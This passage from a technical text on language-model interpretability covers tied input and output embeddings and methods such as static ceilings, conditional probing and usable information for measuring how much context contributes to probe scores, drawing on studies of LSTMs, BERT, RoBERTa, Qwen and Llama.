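When the weights are tied, each token has a single row that receives training signal from both its input and output uses. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derives the consequences for LSTMs, and the derivation carries over to transformers with small changes.

Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $z_i$ the normalised final vector there. The loss at this position is $\ell_i=-\log p_i(t_{i+1})$. Since the logit of $v$ is $U_v\cdot z_i$, the gradient for an output row is

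$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial U_v} = \big(p_i(v)-\mathbb{1}[v=t_{i+1}]\big)\,z_i,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training moves the row in the opposite direction. At "a" in "She filed a suit", the row for "suit" moves towards the final vector, and every other row moves away from it in proportion to its predicted probability. If the model gave "complaint" a probability of 0.2 and "banana" one of 0.00001, the row for "complaint" moves 20,000 times as far as the row for "banana". Because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, every row moves at least a little.

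An input row affects the loss only where its token occurs. Write $\ell=\sum_i \ell_i$ for the loss over the whole text and $S$ for a matrix that serves as both $E$ and $U$. The gradient for a tied row is the sum of the two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S_v} = \underbrace{\sum_{i:\,t_i=v}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i^0}}_{\text{input term}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \big(p_i(v)-\mathbb{1}[v=t_{i+1}]\big)\,z_i}_{\text{output term}}.$$

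The first sum is empty for any token that does not occur in the text. A text of 2,048 tokens contains at most 2,048 distinct tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, at most about 4% of the rows get an input term. All 50,000 rows get an output term, and every position contributes to it.

Press and Wolf concluded that a tied matrix should develop more like an output matrix, and their measurements supported this. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of words in each matrix, then the rank correlation of these distances between matrices. In their larger LSTM, the tied matrix correlated at 0.77 with the untied model's output matrix and at 0.45 with its input matrix. The untied model's two matrices correlated at only 0.16 with each other.

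Reaching every row is not the same as having more influence on it, though. Most contributions to the output term are tiny, and almost every token that the model reads was also the correct prediction one position earlier. In Yao and Xu's approximation, the two roles of a tied matrix therefore have equal weight:

$$\frac{dS_s}{dt} \approx r_s\sum_v \big(n_s(v)+q_s(v)\big)\,S_v.$$

In the tied Qwen2.5-3B, the sum of the two distributions reproduced the main groups of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits. But the equation doesn't explain why a tied matrix would resemble an output matrix more than an input one. If the gradients cause that resemblance, they must do so through terms that the approximation leaves out.

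### Does the gradient imbalance explain the resemblance?

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and measured the sizes of the input and output gradient terms separately over the first 1,000 steps. The output term accounted for about 70% of the total and the input term for about 30%.

One possible reason is that much of the training signal does not reach the layers before the output matrix. The gradient with respect to the logits has one number per vocabulary token. The output matrix receives all of these numbers, but the layers before it receive only their product with $U^\top$, which has $d$ numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that 95 to 99% of the size of the logit gradient lies in directions that this product removes, in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. This percentage does not translate directly into a 70/30 split, because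 $U$ and the layers also rescale what remains.

To test whether the imbalance matters, Lopardo and colleagues then retrained the tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. If nothing else had changed, this would have turned a 30/70 split into roughly 68/32. After 10,000 steps, they compared the resulting matrices with those of the untied model at the same step.

| | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
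|---|---|---|
| Normal gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are very small for an intervention that should have reversed the balance. With one run per condition, a difference of 0.006 could easily be chance. After 1,000 steps, a tenfold increase raised the cosine with the input matrix only from 0.172 to 0.173, and two random matrices of this size would give about 0.17.

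The comparison is partly responsible, because the untied input matrix is still mostly random this early in training and has little structure for a tied matrix to resemble. The drop from 0.384 to 0.369 is more informative because the output matrix had already taken shape. It suggests that the gradient balance has some influence, but most of the resemblance remains when the balance is reversed.

Another explanation is that the input role places fewer constraints on the matrix. Bochkov's models worked almost as well with fixed index codes in $E$ as with a learned table, as long as $U$ was separate and trainable. If the layers can work with nearly any input vectors that identify the tokens, a tied matrix can take the form that suits prediction and still work nearly as well for input. This would produce the same resemblance whatever the size of the gradients. The two explanations could both be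 true, and a fivefold increase in the input gradient would have little effect if the input role places few constraints on the matrix.

### Side effects of tying

With a tied matrix and no layers, the score for repeating a token would be $S_v\cdot S_v$, the squared length of its row, which cannot be negative. Word2vec is close to this case because it has no layers between its two matrices, and Press and Wolf found that tying them made word2vec's vectors much worse. In an LSTM, by contrast, the layers can move the final vector away from the current word.

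In transformers, the early layers of tied models seem to have more of this work to do. Lopardo and colleagues applied the tuned lens to each layer and measured how far the translated predictions were from the model's final ones. At the embedding layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied version. For Qwen3, it was about 25 bits tied and 12 untied.

This fits the theory that untied input rows follow the output rows of likely next tokens, which should make the next token easier to predict from them. The gap narrowed in later layers, so it need not harm the final predictions. But a low score in the first layers of a tied model may be partly due to the tying.

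Rows of a tied matrix also tend to be more similar to one another. Guha calculated the cosines between all pairs of tokens and set a threshold two standard deviations above their mean. The threshold was 0.21 for the tied Qwen2.5-3B and 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-30B-A3B, although both use 2,048-dimensional vectors. The tied Gemma 3 27B, at 0.07, and the untied GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.23, are exceptions. A high threshold can come from a component that all rows share, such as the long average row of GPT-OSS-120B.

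Sharing a matrix $S$ also does not make reading and writing exact opposites. The final vector whose logits come closest to 1 for "suit" and 0 for every other token is the row for "suit" in the transposed pseudoinverse of $S$. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Weight Tying* that this vector generally differs from the input embedding of "suit", which is its row in $S$ itself. The two agree for all tokens only if $S^\top S$ is the identity matrix. Gu and colleagues propose a design that keeps the two sides consistent throughout training. It made continued training of existing models more stable, but the constraint somewhat impaired optimisation in models trained from scratch.

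### Which models tie their weights

Tying removes one of the largest matrices in a small model. In Pythia-70M, the two matrices together make up 73% of the parameters, compared with 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Press and Wolf found that tying also improved predictions. Their large LSTM shrank from 66 to 51 million parameters, and its test perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 78.4 to 74.3.

Untying does not always help a small transformer either. Batley and Saha (2026), in *Leviathan*, trained tied and untied versions of a model with a 200,000-token vocabulary on the same 8.4 billion tokens. The untied version had 611 million parameters instead of 407 million, but its final loss was slightly worse, at 2.801 compared with 2.784. The gap shrank from 0.178 early in training to 0.017 at the end, so the untied model might have overtaken the tied one with more data.

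The input table seems to have been the obstacle, because the loss fell to 2.724 when Batley and Saha kept the separate output matrix but computed the input vectors with a small network that shares parameters between tokens. In an ordinary untied table, training updates each row only when its own token occurs. A probe on $E$ may therefore do badly on rare words because their rows have had little training, rather than because the model does not use the concept.

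Most large open models are now untied, while tying remains common in small ones. The Gemma family is the main exception. The table draws on Lopardo and colleagues, *Kronecker Embeddings*, and Lee and colleagues, and adds the Gemma 4 models described earlier.

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa | all sizes | |
| Gemma 1 to 4 | all sizes | |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B | 8B and larger |
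| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 4B | 8B and larger |
| SmolLM2 | yes | |
| OLMo | first 1B release | later 1B release, OLMo 2 and 3 |
| Pythia | | all sizes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | yes |

For other open models, the configuration file usually has a `tie_word_embeddings` field that shows whether the matrices are tied. The field is worth checking even within a family, because a small and a large Llama or Qwen model can differ in tying as well as size.

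### Does a concept probe work equally well on both?

Alignment scores do not answer this question, because two closely aligned matrices can still differ on the single direction that matters. The direct test is to train the same probe on both matrices of an untied model, using the same training words and the same test words for each. None of the studies of tying described above did this.

Press and Wolf came closest, by correlating the cosines between word vectors in each matrix with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. All the models in the table learned from the same corpus, and each row uses a different set of ratings.

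| | word2vec input | word2vec output | word2vec tied | LSTM input | LSTM output | LSTM tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Verb-143 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| MEN | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rare-Word | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

In the LSTM, the output matrix matched human ratings better than the input matrix on every test, although the difference on rare words was negligible. The tied matrix did about as well as the output matrix. This suggests that word meaning is easier to find in the output matrix than in the input matrix, at least in a small recurrent model from 2016.

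However, cosines weigh all directions according to their variance, so leftover randomness in the input matrix would lower its scores. A trained probe can give more weight to the useful directions, and might show a much smaller difference between the matrices. In current models, researchers have used probes to find exact number values in untied input matrices and WordNet categories in untied output matrices. These studies tested different concepts with different probes, so we can't conclude from them which matrix is better for either concept.

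### What a probe on a tied matrix tests

A probe on a tied matrix tests whether a concept is linearly decodable from the vectors that the model uses for both input and output. If the probe succeeds, the information is available to the first layer whenever the model reads the token. Adding the probe's direction to the final hidden state also changes the scores of possible next tokens, as it would with any unembedding matrix. Both are true whether the concept was learned through the matrix's input role or its output role.

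But a successful probe of a tied matrix does not show that the model needed the concept to process its input. The distinction between "hour" and "house" could enter a tied matrix only because the model has to predict the right noun after "an". In an untied model, the same distinction might be much weaker in $E$. Tied matrices resemble untied output matrices more than untied input matrices, so a result from a tied model is more likely to carry over to the $U$ of an untied model than to its $E$.

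Tying affects how we should interpret some well-known results. Papers often describe BERT's and GPT-2's token vectors as input embeddings, but both models use the same matrix for input and output. The odd neighbours of "suit" in BERT's input matrix therefore come from vectors that were also trained to predict missing words.

A failed probe on a tied matrix applies to both the input and output roles, since both use the same matrix. The layers may still compute the concept from the token's identity. Testing whether a concept belongs more to the input or the output side requires an untied model and matched probes on $E$ and $U$. To measure how tying itself affects the concept, a researcher needs tied and untied models that share their data, size and tokeniser, with several training runs of each.

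## How is the contribution of context measured?

The activation at "suit" in "he wore a suit" combines information from the token's row in $E$ with information that attention has added from the sentence. A probe's score on a layer reflects both. To separate their contributions, we need to know how well a probe could do from the word alone.

### The ceiling for static vectors

A dataset might contain 1,000 occurrences of nouns, half labelled "garment" and half "not a garment". In 800 of these, the word always has the same label, as "jacket" does. The other 200 are occurrences of ambiguous words such as "suit", each of which has one label 60% of the time and the other 40%. For half of these 200 occurrences, the word's more common label is "garment", and for the other half it is "not a garment".

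A probe on static vectors gives a word the same label every time, so it does best by choosing the more common one, which is right for all 800 of the stable occurrences and for 120 of the other 200. No probe on static vectors can therefore exceed 92%, whatever the vectors contain and however large the probe is. In general, the ceiling is

$$A_{\text{static}} = \sum_w p(w)\,\max_y\, p(y\mid w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of occurrences that belong to word $w$ and $p(y\mid w)$ is the share of those with label $y$. A researcher can compute it by counting labels, without training a probe.

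A layer that scores 96% is four points above this ceiling, out of a possible eight. It has recovered half of what only context can supply:

$$\frac{0.96-0.92}{1-0.92}=0.5.$$

The true share could be higher, because the layer may also be losing points on the stable words.

Counts from a small test set put the ceiling too high, because a word that occurs only once seems to have a fixed label. A probe trained on static vectors can score well below the ceiling, especially on words that were not in its training data. A layer may then beat the probe simply because the layer's vectors generalise better to new words. In an experiment with held-out words, only a score above the ceiling computed from counts is clear evidence that context contributes.

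### Which words does a reader stress?

In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) applied this kind of comparison to a recent model, Qwen3.8 27B. They used audiobooks in which software had labeled each word with one of three levels of emphasis, based on the reader's pitch, loudness and timing. Predicting each word's most common label in the training data was correct for 62.0% of the test words. A linear probe on the model's embedding layer scored 62.9%, and one on its best layer scored 66.7%.

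The embedding probe can beat the lookup because it can also make a reasonable guess about rare and new words. So neither score is a strict upper bound, and part of the 3.8-point gain might come from better guesses about such words.

A second measurement rules that out by comparing only occurrences of the same word. The team took 948 words that occurred at least ten times in the test set and were emphasised in some places but not in others. For each word, they computed how often a probe gave a higher score to an emphasised occurrence than to an unemphasised one. A static vector should get 0.5, because it gives every occurrence of a word the same score. The probe got 0.52 on the embedding layer and 0.69 on the best layer. The embedding layer's result may be slightly above 0.5 because of capital letters, since "The" and "the" counted as one word but are different tokens.

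Some of this contextual information is very simple. A classifier given only the word's position in the sentence scored 0.54, or 0.58 excluding final words and words before punctuation.

It is harder to say what share of the possible gain the layer recovered, because the text does not fully determine the labels. When two people had read the same text aloud, their labels agreed on only 63.8% of the words, so no text model could get close to 100%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring probe scores between two reference points: a floor, which is what some simple input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share recovered is

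$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Qwen's best layer recovered only 10% of the headroom between the floor of 62.9% and a ceiling of 100%. It recovered 64% if the ceiling is instead the best text model's score of 68.8%. The true share is between the two, because the real ceiling is at least as high as the best score so far. It is probably much closer to 64%, since fine-tuning larger and newer models barely improved on BERT-base's score.

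The probe must also take one position at a time as input, or it will add context itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave every word a fixed random vector and trained a recurrent network to label whole sentences of these vectors. It reached 66.6%, almost the same score as the linear probe on Qwen's best layer, although random vectors contain no information about language. On Qwen's activations, this network scored 67.8%, so only about one point of its score depends on what Qwen computed.

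With a decoder, the gain also measures only what the preceding words contribute. When the team gave the models each sentence twice and probed the second copy, where the activations can reflect the whole sentence, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

### Baselined probing

The usual way to measure what a layer adds is to train one probe on the layer and another on a static baseline, often the embedding layer, and subtract the scores. Let $B$ be the baseline vector for an occurrence and $h$ the activation at the layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the difference the baselined probing performance:

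$$\mathrm{Perf}(h)-\mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score works well if the layer keeps all the information in the baseline. But a layer may discard information about the word while it adds information about the context, and the difference then shows only the net effect.

Baselined probing can badly underestimate what a layer adds, as the example of the 1,000 nouns shows. Suppose a layer encodes the label perfectly for the 200 ambiguous occurrences and not at all for the other 800. A probe on this layer labels the 200 correctly and is right by chance on half of the 800, so it scores 60%, which is 32 points below the static baseline. By this measure, the layer appears to have lost a great deal and gained nothing. Yet it contains exactly the information that the static vectors lack, and a probe with access to both could label every occurrence correctly.

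A linear probe can use the layer for ambiguous nouns and the static vector for the rest. Suppose the layer contains a single number $r$, which is $+1$ when an ambiguous noun refers to a garment, $-1$ when it refers to something else, and 0 for all other nouns. The joined probe computes $w\cdot B + c\,r + b$, where $B$ is the static vector. If $c$ is large, $r$ determines the result for ambiguous nouns. For other nouns $r$ is zero, so the result depends only on the static vector.

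### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose giving the baseline to both probes:

1. Join the static vector and the activation for each occurrence into one vector $[B;h]$, which is twice as long.
2. Train a probe on these joined vectors and measure its score on test data.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on $[B;0]$, with zeros in place of the activation.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

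The result is the conditional probing performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

For the layer in the example, this difference is $100-92=8$ points, the full contribution of context. The zeros only keep the two probes the same size, so any other constant would work. A researcher can also train the second probe on $B$ alone.

Subtracting the baselined result from the conditional one leaves

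$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}(h),$$

which measures how much the baseline still adds to the layer. This is the information about the label that the layer has lost or made harder to extract. In the example it is 40 points. The 3.8-point gain for emphasis is a baselined result, so it may understate what Qwen's best layer adds.

When a label applies to a whole passage, the baseline has to cover the whole passage too, for example by averaging its static vectors. If Abdelwahab and colleagues had conditioned on the last token alone in their ambition experiment, they would have attributed information to the layers that was already in the vocabulary.

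### Usable information in bits

Accuracy can miss part of what context contributes. Suppose a word refers to a garment in 80% of its occurrences, and context divides all the occurrences into two equal groups, one in which the word always refers to a garment and one in which it does so 60% of the time. "Garment" is still the best answer in both groups, so accuracy stays at 80%, even though a probe can now be certain about half of the occurrences.

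Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by the probability that a probe gives to the correct label. If this probability is $p$, the surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is zero at 100%, one bit at 50%, and two bits at 25%. The average surprise on test data measures the uncertainty about the label that remains when the probe is given the vector.

The underlying theory comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a set of permitted predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ given a vector $R$ is the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors can achieve:

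$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f_R(Y)\big],$$

where $f_R(Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $R$. The usable information in $R$, also called $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction from the uncertainty without any vector:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

Conditional probing estimates the corresponding quantity when the baseline is already available:

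$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y\mid B)=I_{\mathcal V}([B;h]\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y).$$

The table applies these definitions to the 1,000 nouns. With static vectors, the 800 stable occurrences have no uncertainty, and the other 200 have 0.971 bits each, which is the entropy of a 60/40 split. The average is 0.194 bits.

| The probe sees | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
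| nothing | 50% | 1.000 bits | 0.000 bits |
| static vector $B$ | 92% | 0.194 bits | 0.806 bits |
| layer $h$ | 60% | 0.800 bits | 0.200 bits |
| both | 100% | 0.000 bits | 1.000 bits |

Baselined probing gives $0.200-0.806=-0.606$ bits, while conditional probing gives $0.194$ bits.

If the permitted predictors are linear probes, usable information cannot be negative, because a probe can ignore a vector by setting that vector's weights to zero. For the same reason, the conditional result cannot be smaller than the baselined one. Estimates from real data can violate both bounds, since the joined probe has about twice as many weights and can overfit more.

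The amount of usable information depends on which predictors are permitted. Suppose a different layer marks only the 80 occurrences in which an ambiguous noun does not have its usual label. Together with the static vector, this mark determines every label. But a linear probe has only one weight for the mark. To correct every exception, that weight would have to lower the garment score for "suit" and raise it for words that usually don't refer to garments. It can do only one of these, so the probe's accuracy rises from 92% to only 96%. A small neural network could learn the exception rule and reach 100%.

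### What faded in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues first used conditional probing to test whether ELMo's second contextual layer contains less grammatical information than the first or only makes word identity harder to recover, a question raised by earlier work with control tasks. They used ELMo's context-free embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives their results in bits.

| Label | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
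|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse parts of speech, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information that was already in the embedding layer. For grammatical relations, most of the gap remains, so the first layer adds more information than the second about how a word relates to the rest of the sentence.

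The differences for parts of speech are close in size to the method's estimation error. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional result is 0.01 bits below the baselined one, which is impossible in theory, so it must come from estimation error. An error of the same size could change the gap for parts of speech considerably.

The pattern is more convincing in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model similar to BERT, because it spans many layers. According to baselined probing, part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that what the layers add to the embeddings persists much deeper into the model, and only the part-of-speech information already in the embedding layer fades with depth. For grammatical relations, conditioning reduced the differences between layers, and for named entities and sentiment it did not change the trend.

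A layer curve can therefore fall because the model's representations lose information about the word while keeping information from the sentence. Both experiments used older models that had static embeddings and processed text in both directions, so the exact curves may differ for current decoders.

### Can a contextual vector contain less than the word?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues challenged the whole idea of a layer losing information in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information places no limit on the effort needed to extract the answer, and it obeys the data-processing inequality: no computation on $X$ can increase what it reveals about a label $T$,

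$$I(T;f(X))\le I(T;X).$$

The activations for different sentences and positions are almost certain to be different vectors. In principle, then, one could work backwards from the activation at "suit" to the word, and even to the entire sentence. If $R$ is the contextual vector and $W$ the word, it follows that

$$I(T;R)\ge I(T;W).$$

A contextual vector contains at least as much information as the word it belongs to, and at most as much as the sentence. With a perfect probe, the contribution of context would therefore be the same for every layer that keeps sentences distinct, even in a network with random weights. It would measure how ambiguous English words are, not what BERT had learned.

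The paper's experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. The team trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from three kinds of vector: activations from multilingual BERT, static fastText vectors, and static vectors that start random and are trained with the probe. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits (lower is better) for three of the languages.

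| | No vector | BERT | fastText | Initially random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In Turkish, adding context seems to make the label harder to predict, although the inequality rules this out. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The team attribute the negative results to the training data, which is too limited for a probe to learn to recover the word from BERT's vector.

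The two static columns differ by 0.65 bits in Turkish, although both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the label. FastText builds its vectors from character strings, so it can use a word's ending even if the word is rare. The apparent contribution of context in Turkish is $+0.52$ bits against the initially random vectors and $-0.13$ against fastText. Much of a gain over a weak static baseline can therefore come from better generalisation to rare words.

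Context mattered more for grammatical relations. BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, although the largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the total uncertainty.

### Why accessibility matters

Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. If every possible sentence were assigned a different whole number, these numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do, but they would be useless to a linear probe. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about its topic, but anyone without the key can learn the topic only from the plain text. On this view, the layers of a language model make information usable, as decryption does.

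The inequality does not apply to usable information, because the permitted predictors may be unable to undo the computation. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a feature creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. A layer can therefore contain less usable information than the word. The decline in RoBERTa means that a linear probe recovers the part of speech less well from the later layers.

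Hewitt and colleagues also point out that Pimentel's team trained separate probes on the contextual and static vectors, so the gain it measured is in practice a baselined result. This difference would equal the conditional information if the probes were perfect, because the contextual vector includes all the information the word provides. With real probes the two can be very different, as they are for the 200 ambiguous nouns.

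The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the 2020 paper itself calls for a definition of "ease of extraction". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed one that limits the probe's training data rather than its form. Their Bayesian mutual information measures how much a vector reduces the probe's average surprisal after training on $N$ examples. It starts at zero, and its rise with $N$ shows how quickly the information becomes available.

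This measure can be negative. With few examples of grammatical relations, probes overfitted to vectors from BERT and similar models and predicted worse than with no vector. fastText vectors helped even with little data. For English parts of speech, random static vectors needed far more data than fastText but slowly approached its score, as expected if both types of vector identify the word.

Accessibility is a good answer to the original objection, but every result then depends on the choice of probe and, in practice, on the amount of training data. Linear probes are at least a natural choice for a transformer, because each block starts by multiplying the normalised activations by weight matrices. A conditional result is easier to trust if it stays the same when the researcher doubles the training data.

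### Uses on recent models

Recent studies of large models often compare separate probes, as the emphasis study did. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes identified the targeted property correctly in 79% of the requests, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or on sentence embeddings from another model. The gap is good evidence that the probes were not simply relying on wording. It does not measure how much context contributes on ordinary requests, because the test was designed to make surface cues fail.

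Other studies measure usable information without training a probe. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) applies a language model's output matrix to each layer and compares the probability of an answer with and without the question. This measures how much the question helps at each layer. The result can be negative because the output matrix is fixed and can't be trained to ignore an unhelpful activation. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) found that usable information from the context was generally higher in the intermediate layers of Llama models than in the final layer.

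Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a small Othello model. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's baseline features described which player had placed each disc but not any later flips, so the probe needed the model's activations only to work out the flips.

| Labels for each square | Baseline | Activations | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
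| black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.001 |
| mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.180 |

For black and white, the activations add nothing that a linear probe can use, and the probe's 74.5% accuracy is no better than what can be achieved by knowing who placed each disc. For the relative labels, the activations supply nearly all the information that the baseline lacks. Baselined and conditional probing lead to the same conclusion here because the activations either contain almost everything useful in the baseline or, in the first row, add nothing to it.

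Garg's other experiment shows that a conditional gain is hard to compare across datasets. Small transformers learned to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, and linear probes predicted how precise the combined evidence was. For numerical labels like this one, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains. The baseline was the sampling error reported by each study. On noisier test data, the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations recovered 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the model's representation became much worse.

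The possible gain from context also depends on how ambiguous the words are. If only 100 of the 1,000 nouns were ambiguous, the static ceiling would be 96%, and even a layer that resolved every ambiguity could add only four points. A gain half as large on a second corpus may therefore mean only that its words are less ambiguous.

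## In which layers does context change the result?

Attention can add information from other words to a token's vector from the first block onwards, but a probe may need several more blocks before it can tell two uses of a word apart. To see where this becomes possible, researchers train the same kind of probe on every layer and plot its score against depth. These curves are hard to interpret because, besides adding context, the layers assemble words from fragments, add stored facts about them and drop information that later layers don't need.

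### Semantic classes in BERT

Zhao and colleagues did the fullest early study of this kind, using the twelve-block version of BERT. Their Wikipedia corpus labels each use of a word with one of 34 semantic classes, such as location, person or food. For example, "larch" is a tree in some sentences and a programming language in others. The average test word has 1.8 classes, leaving plenty of ambiguity to resolve from context.

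The training set had 35,399 words with 2.2 million occurrences, and the test set had 44,250 words with 2.7 million. For each class, the team trained a neural network with one hidden layer as a binary classifier, so a high score doesn't show that a linear probe would work.

The static condition used word-level labels, such as whether a word ever names a food, and the contextual condition used occurrence-level labels, such as whether the word names a food in that occurrence. A combination of word and class, such as "Airheads" as a film, counted as correct if the network was right on at least half of up to 100 sampled occurrences. This rule hides many errors. A network that was right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 98% of the combinations with 100 occurrences. The rule also puts the static and contextual scores on slightly different scales.

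Among static vectors, BERT's input embeddings had an F1 score of 65.2%, between fastText (62.6%) and GloVe (68.0%). Random vectors scored 26.7%. Word2vec-style vectors trained on the same Wikipedia corpus scored 78.7%, so the choice of training text matters a great deal.

The table gives the scores after each block. The paper's "layer 0" is the first block's output, so it appears here as layer 1. The last column is for static vectors that the team made by averaging each word's activations over its occurrences in the corpus.

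| Layer | One occurrence | Average over occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| 9 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| 11 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| 12 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The contextual score rises at every step, but about two thirds of the total rise has happened by layer 5. The second block adds 4.3 points, while the last two blocks together add only 0.3.

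BERT's early layers capture context no better than a list of the words in the sentence. When the team replaced the activation with the average of the sentence's input embeddings, the score was 67.0%, higher than layer 1's. The average of fastText vectors scored 70.7%, about the same as layer 3. Even an average of random vectors scored 63.0%, because a random vector still identifies its word. Only the later layers score clearly higher than all three averages.

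Averaged activations from layer 1 beat the input embeddings by 9 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to attention combining the pieces of a word. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. When BERT was given a word without a sentence, attention could still combine the word's pieces, but all the layers did about equally badly. The improvement more likely comes from averaging over many sentences, which captures information about the words that usually appear nearby, as word2vec vectors do.

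The best averages come within about two points of the best contextual score, but context contributed to both columns of the table. The averages consist of contextual activations, and a word's average can draw on many sentences, while a single occurrence has only one. The small gap is therefore not enough to support the paper's suggestion that BERT's success may owe more to its learning architecture than to contextualisation.

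### How many neighbouring words matter?

Zhao and colleagues also cut each sentence to a window of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on either side of the target. All layers improved with more context, but most of the improvement came from the first two to four words on each side. In "The Azande speak Zande", for instance, the verb is enough to identify "Zande" as a language rather than a people.

The higher layers' advantage was small in narrow context windows and larger in wide ones. The extra layers helped only when there were other words to use, which is better evidence than the layer curve alone that BERT's improvement with depth comes from context.

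A second experiment seems to support the same conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence. The team fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech while allowing each word to attend only to its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 88.6% with no neighbours, 97.3% with two on each side and 97.7% with no limit. But the limit applies to each block separately, and a word's neighbours have already received information from their own neighbours. With two neighbours on each side, a word can therefore receive information from up to 24 words away in each direction after twelve blocks. The semantic-class experiment avoids this problem because it removed the distant words from the input.

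Sometimes the surrounding sentence doesn't help in any layer. One test sentence says that an actor "had been in Goodfellas", which hardly shows that Goodfellas is a film unless the reader already knows the title. In another, BERT's tokeniser splits "glutamate" into four pieces and the nearby "neurotransmitters" into six, and the network fails to assign "glutamate" to biology.

### Assembling names from fragments

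A word split into several tokens can need early layers even if it has only one meaning, as the jump in accuracy for Russian words suggested. For example, Llama-2-7B's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found traces of this process in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. They then tested the probes on names about which the models could correctly complete a fact, at the last token of each name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars".

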